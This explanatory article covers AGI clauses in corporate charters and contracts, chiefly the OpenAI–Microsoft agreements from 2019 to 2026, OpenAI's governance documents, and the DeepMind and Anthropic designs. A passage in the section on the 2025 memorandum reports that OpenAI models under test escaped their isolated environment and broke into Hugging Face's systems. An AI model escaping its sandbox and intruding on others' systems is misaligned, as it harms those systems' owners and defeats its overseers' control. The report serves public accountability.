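# AGI clauses in corporate charters and commercial contracts

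## What an AGI clause is, and what depended on it between OpenAI and Microsoft

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means an AI system that can match or exceed people across a broad range of intellectual work. An AGI clause is a provision in a legal document that changes rights, payments or duties when someone builds such a system. A licence may end, a partner may no longer owe a share of its revenue, or a company may become free to do work that the contract had prohibited. Most contract conditions depend on events that anyone can observe, such as a date, a sale or a regulator's approval. AGI is harder to use as a condition because researchers disagree about what it is and have no accepted test for it.

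The best-known AGI clause limited Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology. It dates from 2019, and billions of dollars depended on its wording. The two companies rewrote it more than once before dropping it in an amendment of 27 April 2026 (Willison 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*).

### OpenAI, its nonprofit parent and Microsoft's money

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. In 2019 the nonprofit set up a for-profit subsidiary to pay for the large amount of computing power its research needed. Investors in this "capped-profit" company could earn up to a set multiple of their investment, and anything above that went to the nonprofit, which also controlled the subsidiary. Altman later told a conference, according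 to The Decoder, that OpenAI had not foreseen that it would have a product business or how much money it would need to raise, and that in hindsight it would have chosen a different structure. In October 2025 the subsidiary became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside profit, and the nonprofit renamed itself the OpenAI Foundation.

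Microsoft supported OpenAI early but had doubts about it. GeekWire reviewed more than 200 documents from the lawsuit in which Musk accuses OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit mission and Microsoft is a co-defendant. Musk's side chose the exhibits, so the record is partial, but many are emails from the time. In 2016 Altman negotiated a $50 million donation of computing from Microsoft, spread over three years, and OpenAI moved its work from Amazon's cloud to Microsoft's Azure. By January 2018 Microsoft executives were unsure whether to do more. Harry Shum, who led AI research there, wrote that on a visit to OpenAI a year earlier he "was not able to see any immediate breakthrough in AGI". An email from June 2019 suggests that they changed their minds partly out of fear of Google, whose lead in training large models had alarmed Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer.

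In July 2019 Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion, with an option on a second billion. Its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, was unimpressed by the cap on profits, noting that it was larger than 90 percent of public companies. She expected the main return to come from OpenAI's spending on Azure. The investment also gave Microsoft a veto over certain "Major Decisions", including changes to OpenAI's structure. These decisions needed the approval of a majority of the limited partners, counted by money contributed, and Microsoft had contributed 85 percent.

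The best public outline of the contracts is *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). The CMA spent over a year examining whether Microsoft had gained control of OpenAI, and decided that it had strong influence but not control. The document draws on the agreements and on internal documents from both companies, though the published version omits material the companies asked to keep confidential. Microsoft and OpenAI signed a Joint Development and Commercialisation Agreement and a Limited Partnership Agreement in July 2019. They replaced both in March 2021, when Microsoft invested more money (up to $2 billion, according to GeekWire), and again in January 2023, when it invested $10 billion. The 2023 commercial agreement had a term of about eight years, ending in 2030. A further investment in October 2024 brought Microsoft's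 total to more than $13 billion.

Despite its investment, Microsoft had no seat on the nonprofit's board, which had the power to decide that OpenAI had reached AGI. The CMA found that Microsoft had a right to appoint a director of the nonprofit under the 2019 and 2021 agreements but never used it, and that the 2023 agreements did not include this right. In November 2023 the board dismissed Altman and told Microsoft less than an hour before announcing it. Altman returned within days, with Microsoft's help. Microsoft then obtained the right to send a non-voting observer to the board, but gave up that right in July 2024.

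### The six parts of an AGI clause

Anyone drafting or reading an AGI clause can look for six parts:

- The definition is the description of what counts as AGI. It may describe what a system can do, or, as in the "sufficient AGI" threshold reported for the 2023 Microsoft terms, how much profit a system could generate.
- The declarer is the person or body whose statement that AGI has arrived sets the clause in motion.
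- The checker is whoever can confirm or reject that statement, such as a panel of experts.
- The consequence is the change in rights, payments or duties.
- The remedy is what a party can do if it believes that the other side declared AGI wrongly, or held back a declaration that it should have made.
- The expiry is the date after which AGI no longer makes a difference, because the rights in question have run out or become fixed.

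A strong part of an AGI clause can make up for a weak one. A loose definition does less harm when both sides trust the body that applies it, and letting a party with money at stake declare AGI does less harm when someone else checks its work. Expiry is the easiest part to overlook. A payment that runs "until AGI", with no final cutoff date, continues indefinitely if AGI never arrives or nobody declares it.

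The consequence deserves the closest reading because it determines how much either side would gain from a fight over the rest of the clause. Drafters can write it in several ways that look alike in a press summary. A carve-out leaves the existing licence in force but excludes AGI from it. A termination ends the licence for old systems as well as new ones. A release frees a party from a restriction that applied until then. The Microsoft contract contained carve-outs and, by October 2025, elements of the other two. Much of the confusion about it comes from commentators who treated one kind as another.

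### 2019: a licence for "pre-AGI" technology

When OpenAI (2019) announced Microsoft's investment, it said that it needed money for computing and that building a product, the obvious way to raise it, would have meant changing its focus. Instead, it would "license some of our pre-AGI technologies" and make Microsoft its preferred partner for selling them.

Under that wording, Microsoft would have kept everything it already had but would have had no claim to the AGI. The Decoder, citing the *Financial Times*, reported that the carve-out was meant to keep a potentially very powerful technology out of commercial use. It also fitted the rest of the structure, which capped how much money investors could take out of OpenAI.

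The CMA found that under the 2019 agreements Microsoft alone was responsible for commercialising new AI technologies from the partnership, and that OpenAI gained some right to sell them itself only in 2021. So for the first two years, Microsoft would sell whatever fell short of AGI, and OpenAI would keep AGI itself. Microsoft probably thought it was giving up little, since its head of AI research had seen no sign of AGI and its finance chief was counting on cloud revenue. When OpenAI announced the cloud deal, it attached no AGI limit to it. Microsoft became the exclusive provider, and the two companies were to build a platform on Azure "which will scale to AGI".

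The contract stayed confidential for years and became public as an exhibit in the trial of *Musk v. Altman*. *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), a short item in The Verge's coverage of the trial, gives the contract's length as 36 pages and quotes its definition of AGI, "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". This is almost word for word the definition in the OpenAI Charter, the statement of principles that OpenAI published in April 2018. The account of how AGI would have affected Microsoft's rights in 2019 comes from OpenAI's own announcement and the CMA's summary, not from the contract text. Both describe a carve-out, and because OpenAI was a party to the contract and the CMA had the power to demand documents, the general shape of the account is fairly safe. The exact words of the licence could still matter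 a great deal in a dispute.

### 2023: new models, the cloud and a bar on Microsoft's own research

By 2023 the carve-out had become valuable. ChatGPT had reached 100 million users within two months of its release in November 2022, and Microsoft was building OpenAI's models into its search engine, office software and Windows. The CMA describes Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's intellectual property (IP) at this stage as exclusive, with two exceptions: OpenAI kept identical rights for itself, and it alone had rights in certain carved-out IP, "including in relation to AGI".

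OpenAI described the same terms on its website that year, in a passage VentureBeat quoted. Once the board decided that the company had attained AGI, the system would fall outside "IP licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft", which covered only "pre-AGI technology".

How much Microsoft stood to lose depends on how one reads "pre-AGI", and commentators disagree. Willison describes a clause under which Microsoft's commercial IP rights would become "null and void". On that reading, Microsoft would have had to remove OpenAI's models from products already on sale. GeekWire describes a much narrower effect, in which a declaration of AGI would have cut Microsoft off from future models. OpenAI's wording and the CMA's both support the narrower reading, since each excludes AGI from the licence and neither mentions the loss of older systems.

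Even the narrower reading is ambiguous, because "pre-AGI technology" could mean technology made before AGI arrives or technology that falls short of AGI, whenever it is made. Suppose OpenAI had declared AGI and then, six months later, released a small, cheap model that plainly did not meet the definition. Microsoft would have had a right to that model only under the second meaning. A company that sells software built on its partner's models would care about this right at least as much as about access to the AGI itself, because most of its customers would be using the small model. A drafter can remove the ambiguity with one sentence stating whether the licence covers later systems that fall below the threshold.

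The effect on the cloud business is less clear. Under the 2023 agreement OpenAI had to host all its models and services on Azure and to buy dedicated supercomputers from Microsoft. In January 2025 the companies loosened this. Microsoft kept exclusivity over OpenAI's API, the interface through which other companies' software calls OpenAI's models, but for new computing capacity it now had only a right of first refusal, meaning a right to be offered the business before anyone else. The CMA's description of these cloud terms contains no exception for AGI. OpenAI's phrase "other commercial terms", on the other hand, is wide enough to cover hosting, and on a literal reading it would have let OpenAI run an AGI on anyone's machines. The same phrase might have put an AGI's earnings outside the revenue share. That was no small sum. The Decoder, relaying *The Information*, put the share that OpenAI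 paid Microsoft at 20 percent, and OpenAI's revenue, by GeekWire's figures, rose from $2 billion in 2023 to more than $20 billion in 2025. If the percentage applied to all of it, Microsoft's share was running at over $4 billion a year by the end. (Money also flowed the other way, since the contract had Microsoft sharing revenue with OpenAI.)

Another restriction, which applied before AGI was achieved, barred Microsoft from building AGI itself. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the bar was to last until 2030, according to The Decoder, and the press gave more detail in November 2025, after the bar had ended. Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) describes a contractual ban on pursuing AGI. Fortune (2025) adds that the agreement capped the size of any model Microsoft could train, measured by the computing used to train it. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI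 chief, told Fortune that "for a company of our scale, that's a big limitation". None of these reports identifies the version of the contract that introduced the bar, though its end date matches that of the 2023 agreement. The reports describe the contract without quoting it, but the joint statement of October 2025 supports them by listing freedom to pursue AGI among the things that Microsoft "can now" do.

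Fortune explains FLOPS, the unit of the cap, as calculations per second. But a limit on the size of a training run has to be based on the total number of calculations, because a slower machine can train the same model by running for longer. A contract that includes this kind of limit should specify which quantity is meant.

If OpenAI's board had declared AGI in 2026, for example, the carve-out would have denied Microsoft any right to the new system. The bar would also have prohibited Microsoft from building a rival to it for another four years, unless the bar had an exception that the press did not report.

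### October 2025: AGI loses some of its force

OpenAI's plan to become a public benefit corporation gave Microsoft a chance to change this. The conversion was a Major Decision, so it needed Microsoft's approval, and an investment round led by SoftBank depended on OpenAI completing it by the end of 2025. The Decoder reported during the talks that Microsoft wanted to remove the AGI clause entirely and extend its IP rights past 2030. OpenAI wanted to pay a smaller share of its revenue. The companies signed a memorandum of understanding on 11 September 2025 and closed the deal on 28 October. After the deal, Microsoft held about 27 percent of the new corporation, worth roughly $135 billion.

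OpenAI and Microsoft kept the clause but considerably changed its consequences, which they published in a joint statement (OpenAI, 2025). The statement only summarizes the contract, but both parties endorsed it, and it is more precise than most of the reporting that followed.

Microsoft's largest gain was a longer term for its rights to OpenAI's models and products. These now ran through 2032 and included models made after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails", a phrase the companies left undefined. This removed the carve-out for AGI at the centre of the 2019 deal. AGI would still have ended Microsoft's exclusive rights to the IP and to hosting OpenAI's API. OpenAI could then have licensed the same models to Microsoft's competitors, though Microsoft would have kept its own rights to them.

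The companies set separate terms for research IP, which the joint statement defines as the confidential methods OpenAI uses to develop models and systems. Microsoft's rights to it were to last until the expert panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first, so AGI could only have ended them earlier. GeekWire writes that Microsoft's IP rights ran through 2032 "regardless" of a declaration, which is true of models and products but not of research. The Decoder gives the research term correctly. GeekWire also writes that the panel declares AGI, but in the joint statement OpenAI makes the declaration and the panel verifies it.

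The companies' definition of research IP excluded model architecture, model weights (the numbers that a model learns in training), the code for running and fine-tuning models, and IP in data-centre hardware and software. Microsoft kept its rights to all of these after the research term ended, and together they are most of what an engineer would need to run an OpenAI model. But the definition included any models "intended for internal deployment or research only". Under that wording, if OpenAI had built an AGI, had the panel verify it and then used it only internally, Microsoft would have had no right to it, so the right to post-AGI models was worth most for models that OpenAI chose to sell.

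Microsoft also became free to pursue AGI, alone or with others, and announced a superintelligence team under Suleyman nine days after the deal closed. If it used OpenAI's IP to pursue AGI, its models had to stay under compute thresholds before any declaration of AGI. The companies described these thresholds as significantly larger than the systems then used to train leading models. A declaration would have helped Microsoft by lifting this limit, but that effect was small compared with the other consequences.

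The revenue share was to continue until the panel verified AGI, with payments spread over a longer period than before. The joint statement gives a last date for the research rights and for the licence, but none for the revenue share, so a full contract would have to specify when the payments would stop if the panel never verified AGI. It would also have to specify whether OpenAI would still owe deferred payments after verification, for example if it had put off part of what it owed for 2026 and the panel verified AGI in 2027.

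Some of the largest items in the deal had no stated connection to AGI. OpenAI committed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's new computing capacity. Microsoft's shares in OpenAI did not depend on AGI either. Hood had predicted in 2019 that the money would come from the cloud business, and by 2025 Microsoft had made much of its interest in OpenAI independent of the clause.

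| What AGI would have affected | 2019 terms | 2023 terms | October 2025 terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models | Covers "pre-AGI" technology; AGI stays with OpenAI | Exclusive, with AGI carved out; press accounts describe a loss of access to future models | Continues through 2032, post-AGI models included; exclusivity ends at AGI |
| Research methods | No separate term announced | No separate term announced | Rights end when the panel verifies AGI or after 2030, whichever is first |
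| Cloud | Azure exclusive; no AGI limit announced | Azure exclusive, loosened in January 2025; OpenAI put AGI outside "other commercial terms" | API exclusivity ends at AGI; no AGI condition announced for the $250 billion purchase |
| Revenue share | No AGI effect announced | Possibly outside the share, under "other commercial terms" | Ends when the panel verifies AGI |
| Microsoft's own AGI work | No bar announced | Barred until 2030, by press reports | Allowed; compute thresholds on work with OpenAI's IP end at a declaration |

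The terms in the last column are not all tied to the same event, which is a drafting problem. In the joint statement, exclusivity lasts "until" AGI, the compute thresholds last until OpenAI declares AGI, and the revenue share and research rights last until the panel verifies it. Weeks or months could pass between the declaration and its verification. During that time, Microsoft would have been free of the thresholds while still collecting its revenue share, and the two companies could have argued over whether OpenAI could already sign a licence with Amazon or Google. The contract may well have settled the point. A drafter should name one event and use the same words for it throughout.

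### The joint statement of February 2026

The arrangement came under strain four months later, on 27 February 2026, when OpenAI announced new funding and new partners, including Amazon, Microsoft's main rival in cloud computing. The same day, OpenAI and Microsoft issued a second joint statement saying that the October terms still held (OpenAI, 2026). They said Microsoft's licence was still exclusive and the revenue share was unchanged. They added that the share had always included revenue from OpenAI's partnerships with other cloud providers, so the Amazon deal would earn Microsoft money too.

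The companies described Azure's exclusivity more narrowly in the new statement than in the old one. In October they had written of "Azure API exclusivity". Now they wrote that Azure was the exclusive provider of *stateless* APIs, which handle each request on its own and keep no memory of earlier ones. Services that keep such a memory, as an AI agent working on a long task would, seem to have been open to other clouds. The companies presented this as what they had agreed all along. If so, Microsoft would have lost less hosting business because of AGI than the October summary suggested, since its exclusive rights were smaller to begin with.

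They also confirmed that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it remained the same, but they did not publish the definition. The wording of the 2019 agreement became public through the Musk trial that spring, after the clause was gone.

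## Writing AGI into a company's founding and governing documents

Only OpenAI and Microsoft could enforce the contract between them. OpenAI has also made commitments about AGI to the public, to investors and to two state governments. Each commitment's strength depends largely on the kind of document that contains it, because that determines who can sue OpenAI.

### Who can enforce each kind of document

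A corporation's directors have to respect the purpose stated in its certificate of incorporation. A charity has no shareholders to enforce that purpose, so the state attorney general enforces it on the public's behalf. California's attorney general supervises charities that do business or hold assets in the state, even if they incorporated elsewhere. OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation based in San Francisco, so the attorneys general of both states oversee it.

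In a public benefit corporation, shareholders can sue if the directors fail to weigh the stated benefit. Delaware law limits this right to those who hold at least 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. The people the company is supposed to benefit have no such right.

A published charter is much weaker because it is neither filed with the state nor signed with another party, and the company can edit it at will. Outsiders have little basis to sue over it unless it misleads customers or investors. But it can gain legal force when a binding document refers to it.

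Investor terms are a contract that investors can enforce, but AGI tends to appear in them as a warning, which protects the company. An investor who has accepted in writing that the mission comes before profit will struggle to complain when the company puts the mission first.

If a company gives a regulator an undertaking, the regulator can enforce it, and the company usually cannot withdraw it on its own. Members of the public can only press the regulator to act.

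The sellers of a company can also make the buyer promise how it will treat any AGI the company builds. But once the sale closes, the buyer owns the company that would want to enforce the promise, so the acquisition agreement has to give the right to enforce it to someone the buyer does not control.

### OpenAI's certificate and Charter

OpenAI's original certificate of incorporation, filed in Delaware on 8 December 2015, does not mention AGI. OpenAI later attached a copy to its *Initial Registration Form* (2017) for California's registry of charities. The nonprofit's specific purpose was to fund "research, development and distribution of technology related to artificial intelligence". The technology was to benefit the public, and OpenAI would try to make it open source "when applicable".

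AGI entered OpenAI's certificate through an amendment. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, from a coalition that opposed OpenAI's restructuring, quotes the purpose from a version dated April 2020: "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) prints this wording under the 2015 filing date in its list of trial exhibits. The copy in California's registry with that date has the older wording, so The Verge probably attached the original date to the amended text. The amendment also changed the promise about open source, so that OpenAI would now seek to "distribute" the technology, which it can do by selling access.

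OpenAI could make such changes without asking anyone outside its board. Under the bylaws it filed in 2017, members voted on amendments to the certificate, and the directors were the only members. The main outside limit was charity law. The certificate dedicates the nonprofit's property "irrevocably" to its stated purposes, and an attorney general can object if a board tries to use it for anything else.

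The amended purpose applies both before and after AGI exists, and it does not oblige OpenAI to build AGI. Not For Private Gain emphasizes that although OpenAI is trying to build AGI, its charitable purpose is that AGI should benefit everyone, whoever builds it. The purpose as quoted does not define AGI, but this matters less than it would in the Microsoft contract, because nobody's rights begin or end when a system qualifies as AGI.

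OpenAI published the definition of AGI that it later used with Microsoft in its Charter of April 2018. In the Charter, OpenAI commits to use any influence it gains over AGI's deployment for the benefit of all, and to avoid uses that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". It also says that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to put someone else's interests first, such as a trustee's duty to the beneficiaries of a trust. A company does not create one by announcing it on a website, and the Charter gives no one the right to sue on humanity's behalf.

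When OpenAI (2025) defended its restructuring in a letter to California's attorney general, it quoted its mission from the Charter but replaced the definition of AGI with an ellipsis, perhaps only to save space. Still, the agreement that OpenAI and the attorney general signed five months later uses "AGI" several times without defining it.

OpenAI has also described its mission differently in different documents. Fortune (2026) compared nine years of the nonprofit's tax returns and found six changes to the mission statement, the last of which removed every reference to safety. These changes did not alter the legal purpose, because a tax return does not amend a certificate. But because the wording varies, a regulator should tie an undertaking to one named text.

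### What OpenAI told its investors

OpenAI warned prospective investors in a 2018 term sheet about the role of money "in a post-AGI world". The warning gave them no rights and did not require OpenAI to do anything when AGI arrived. It protected OpenAI, because investors could not easily claim they had not been warned if AGI made financial returns meaningless or OpenAI gave AGI's benefits away.

The later investor terms went further by referring to the Charter, a page on OpenAI's website, in a binding contract. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023) governed one of the companies in the capped-profit group. A notice to investors at the front states that the company may never make a profit, and that the duty to the mission and the principles in the Charter "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit".

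*What OpenAI told California's Attorney General*, an analysis posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats the same sentence as a legal duty on the people running the company. Because of the notice, investors would have had little ground to sue them for withdrawing a profitable product to honour the Charter. It is less clear that anyone could have used the sentence to force them to withdraw one. The other parties to the agreement were investors, who had the least reason to want that, so in practice enforcing it fell to the nonprofit that controlled the group.

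The nonprofit's board apparently also had a much more drastic power. OpenAI (2024) published messages from October 2022 that include a draft reply to Musk about the company's structure. According to the draft, the capped-profit terms allowed the board to "cancel all equity if needed for safety". As described, this power depended on safety rather than AGI, so the board could have used it without deciding whether a system met any definition of AGI, and years before one did.

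### The 2025 certificate and the attorneys general

The conversion to a public benefit corporation (PBC) put this order of priorities at risk. Not For Private Gain pointed out during the negotiations that directors of a Delaware PBC do not have to put the mission first unless the certificate requires it.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware used their power over the nonprofit to restore part of the old priority. California's conditions are in its Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), signed on 27 October, the day before the restructuring closed. Delaware's attorney general set almost the same conditions in a Statement of No Objection. Not For Private Gain (2026) compares the two documents paragraph by paragraph and finds one main difference, which is that only California required OpenAI to keep its headquarters in the state.

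According to the memorandum, Article III of the certificate of the new public benefit corporation (PBC) states the company's mission, which must be identical to the nonprofit's. The PBC cannot amend it without the nonprofit's written approval, and the nonprofit must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before approving. The directors may balance the mission against profit on most matters, but on "safety and security issues" they may consider only the mission, not the shareholders' financial interests.

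OpenAI also agreed to keep its Safety and Security Committee under the nonprofit, with a chair who does not sit on the PBC's board. The committee can halt a model's release even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified in the Musk trial that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, according to Not For Private Gain.

None of these duties begins or changes when AGI arrives. The California Attorney General usually mentions AGI in the memorandum alongside ordinary AI, as in OpenAI's promise to reduce risks from "the development and deployment of AI and of AGI". A drafter who applies the same duty to both does not need to define the boundary between them. The drawback is that the company's duties do not become stricter as its systems become more powerful, unless someone uses a general power such as the committee's.

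The California attorney general has a clear way to enforce the memorandum with the nonprofit. Either party can take a dispute to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither can end the memorandum without the other's written consent. But the PBC, which builds and sells the models, did not sign in its own name, so several of the commitments are a parent's promises about what its subsidiary will do.

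Some conditions are easy to check. OpenAI had a year to appoint a second director who would sit only on the nonprofit's board. The *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a harsh assessment by the company's critics, accepts that OpenAI met this condition about six weeks early by appointing the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano on 9 September 2026.

The mission-only rule is much harder to check because it governs what directors think about. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the rule, partly because staff had linked suspicious activity to the test weeks earlier and decided they did not have to stop it. This is evidence of a bad decision, but it does not show that anyone weighed profit in making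 it. The attorney general would need minutes, messages or testimony to prove that. OpenAI also has not said publicly what it counts as a safety or security issue, so outsiders cannot tell which decisions the rule covers.

| Document | Is AGI defined? | What OpenAI undertook | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate of 2015 | AGI not mentioned | To fund AI research for the public benefit | State attorneys general |
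| Certificate as amended by 2020 | Not in the stated purpose | To ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity | State attorneys general |
| Charter, 2018 | Yes | To share AGI's benefits, and to stop competing with a safer project that is ahead | Nobody directly |
| Investor terms, 2018 and 2023 | Not in the warnings | To put the mission and, by 2023, the Charter before profit | The parties, though the terms mainly protect OpenAI |
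| PBC certificate, 2025 | Not in the mission shared with the nonprofit | To pursue the mission, and consider nothing else on safety | The nonprofit, through its control of the board; shareholders with a large enough stake |
| Memorandum, 2025 | No | To publish the Charter, keep the safety rules and give notice of major changes | California's attorney general |

### The promise to stop competing and start assisting

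One commitment in the Charter does have a trigger. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI will "stop competing with and start assisting" it. OpenAI says it is concerned that the last stage of AGI development could become a race that leaves no time for safety precautions. It plans to work out the details in "case-by-case agreements", but suggests "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

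OpenAI had a good reason to choose a forecast, since a promise that took effect only once a rival had built AGI would come too late to prevent a race. But the Charter does not say whose estimate counts, and two informed people can look at the same evidence and put the odds at 40 and 60 percent. A company that wanted to keep competing could always estimate the odds at slightly below even.

It is also unclear what "success" means when several companies are close. Suppose AGI is 80 percent likely to arrive within two years and four companies, including OpenAI, are equally likely to build it first. Each has a 20 percent chance of being first, so no company meets the condition if success means building AGI first. If success means building AGI at all within two years, all four might meet the condition. OpenAI seems to have written the promise for a race with one clear leader, and the Charter has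 no rule for choosing among several rivals that qualify.

The other conditions are no easier to apply. OpenAI gives no test for whether a project is "value-aligned" or "safety-conscious". To "stop competing" could mean ending OpenAI's own attempt to build AGI or withdrawing ChatGPT from sale. Assistance could range from sharing safety research to handing over computing power and staff, and nothing obliges the rival to accept it. An agreement between rivals not to compete may also break antitrust law, which the Charter does not address.

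A rival could not enforce the promise because it has no contract with OpenAI. Before October 2025, the investor terms at least protected managers who chose to honour it. The nonprofit's board can still press the PBC's directors to keep the promise, because it appoints them and can remove them. The board might also rely on the mission-only rule. OpenAI put the promise under the heading "Long-term safety", and if the decision to stop is a safety issue, the rule bars the directors from considering how much stopping would cost the shareholders. That would be a strong argument, though OpenAI could reply that whether to stay in business is a commercial question with some safety consequences.

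The attorneys general's conditions do not clearly require OpenAI to keep the promise. According to Not For Private Gain, they require the PBC to adopt the Charter as the principles by which it carries out its mission. In the memorandum, the California Attorney General and OpenAI agreed that the PBC will "publish" the Charter, "which describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission". The second half of that sentence supports the coalition's interpretation, but the sentence clearly requires only publication. The memorandum also identifies the Charter by its web address and does not attach a copy. OpenAI must give notice before it approves a change to the mission, but the memorandum has no similar requirement for changes to the Charter. If OpenAI deleted the promise from the page, it could argue that it was still publishing the Charter. A regulator can prevent this argument by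 attaching the text and requiring consent to any amendment.

In 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have changed its definition of AGI or its promise to stop and assist. Both were on its website in August, and the promise matched, word for word, the copy that AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, held in early April. But *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published on 26 April, the day before the Microsoft clause ended, gives a new list of five principles "that guide our work", and the promise is not among them. The nearest equivalent is an expectation that OpenAI will sometimes need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before it goes further, which is a much smaller commitment than a promise to stop competing.

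Euronews (2026) compared the two documents and treated the new one as a change of principles. Altman did not write that it replaced the Charter. He promised to be "transparent about when, how, and why our operating principles change", which makes the silence about stop-and-assist harder to explain. The Charter is the relevant document for the memorandum.

Even OpenAI's critics have mostly asked whether the company still stands by its promise, rather than whether the promise's condition has been met. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain called on OpenAI to confirm that it remained committed and to describe how it had prepared. The coalition did not argue that any rival had already reached the threshold, but it cited an interview in which Altman said he expected that by the end of the year OpenAI would have an internal system he would call AGI.

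This forecast would help both sides in a dispute. If OpenAI's chief executive expects AGI within months, he can hardly give a rival of similar ability less than an even chance of building it within two years, so a critic could fairly easily show that the numerical part of the example was met. But the rival must also come close "before we do", and OpenAI could cite the same forecast as evidence that it was ahead. The two sides would then dispute which company was leading and whether the leader was safe enough to deserve help, and the Charter leaves both judgments to OpenAI.

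### Two other designs: DeepMind and Anthropic

In 2014, Google bought DeepMind, a London laboratory whose founders were already trying to build AGI. Hal Hodson reported in The Economist's magazine *1843* in 2019 that, before the sale, the two sides had signed an agreement giving an ethics board control of the core technology if DeepMind built AGI. The agreement he described goes further than anything in OpenAI's deal with Microsoft, because it would have taken control of the technology away from the company's owner.

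Neither company has published the agreement, so its definition of AGI, its procedure for declaring AGI and the board's membership are not public. All three would determine whether the arrangement could work. Google owns DeepMind, pays its staff and runs the data centres it uses, so an ethics board would need a way to enforce its rights despite Google's control. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that DeepMind had tried for years to get more legal independence and that Google had ended the talks.

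Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, set up its governance without referring to AGI. Its certificate of incorporation commits it to the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before a planned public offering. "Advanced AI" is even vaguer than "AGI", but no right or payment depends on the term, as with OpenAI's mission.

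Anthropic relies on a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, to protect this purpose. The trust has five trustees, and Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes rules meant to keep them free of any financial interest in the company. They hold Class T shares, which carry no right to profits but let them elect some of the directors. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that the trustees would at first choose one director out of five, then two and eventually three, as time passed or the company reached certain fundraising milestones. Anthropic thus transferred power gradually, using conditions anyone can check, without having to decide how capable its models had become.

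The cover page of Anthropic's securities filing, which summarizes who will control the company, also contains no AGI threshold. The trust's directors will form a majority of the board. A company belonging to the founders will hold a single Class F share with 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other directors. Drawing on the full filing, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust will run Anthropic only after enough of the founders have left.

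Anthropic still has to decide what its purpose requires. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), experts noted that the company has wide leeway in measuring whether it benefits society. One of them, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, expects the real test to come when the public benefit "becomes costly". In its public benefit report, Anthropic (2026) assesses itself against five goals it chose itself, the first being that "the technical problems of AI safety are solved", and the trustees add a commentary at the end. Unlike readers of OpenAI's Charter, the trustees can replace the directors they elected if they think the company is failing, and they don't first have to prove that anyone has built AGI.

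## Defining the threshold by what a system can do

OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI by the work it could do. In its Charter, OpenAI describes "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and the 2019 contract has nearly the same phrase. Willison found that wording in an archived copy of the Charter from March 2019, four months before the deal, so the companies probably copied the definition from OpenAI's website. (They later added a profit test to it, by the account in The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*.)

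In a dispute, OpenAI would usually have wanted a test that was easy to meet and Microsoft a hard one, because Microsoft would have lost rights or revenue once AGI was reached. OpenAI would want the opposite under its Charter's promise to stop competing with a safer rival, so arguing for an easy test against Microsoft could cause it trouble later.

### Reading the definition term by term

"Highly autonomous" could describe a system that completes an assignment without help, or one that works as an employee does, finding out what needs doing and dealing with colleagues and customers for months at a time. The first reading favors OpenAI and the second favors Microsoft. Safety features complicate both. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for its leading model of September 2026, the model fills routine gaps in its instructions but waits for the user on consequential decisions.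 Microsoft could call that a lack of autonomy, and OpenAI could answer that good employees also ask before they commit the firm's money. A drafter can avoid this argument by stating whether the test applies to the system as sold or to the same system without its restrictions.

The next word, "system", is plural in the Charter, but *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* quotes it from the contract in the singular. If a single system has to do most valuable work by itself, Microsoft gains, because OpenAI cannot count together the abilities of one model that is good at law and another that is good at chip design. OpenAI gains if several models working together under one piece of software count as a system. Many commercial contracts have a standard clause saying that the singular includes the plural, which would strengthen OpenAI's case. Microsoft would also have lost more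 under this broad reading, because OpenAI could have claimed that the carve-out covered every model in the group, including small ones that fell far short of AGI on their own.

To "outperform" a person may mean to do better work, or to do equally good work faster or more cheaply, which is how many employers would see it. Counting cost and speed would help OpenAI, while Microsoft would benefit from a test of quality alone, which a system that only matched people would fail. Counting cost could also help Microsoft if a system did better work than people but cost more to run than they earn. It is also unclear whether the system must actually be doing the work. The contract says "outperforms", whereas OpenAI (2025), in its counterclaims against Musk, described AGI as AI "with the ability to outperform humans". Microsoft could have argued that nobody can know whether a system outperforms people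 until customers use it. The Reuters column *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* raises the same problem and adds that legal or ethical concerns might slow that use.

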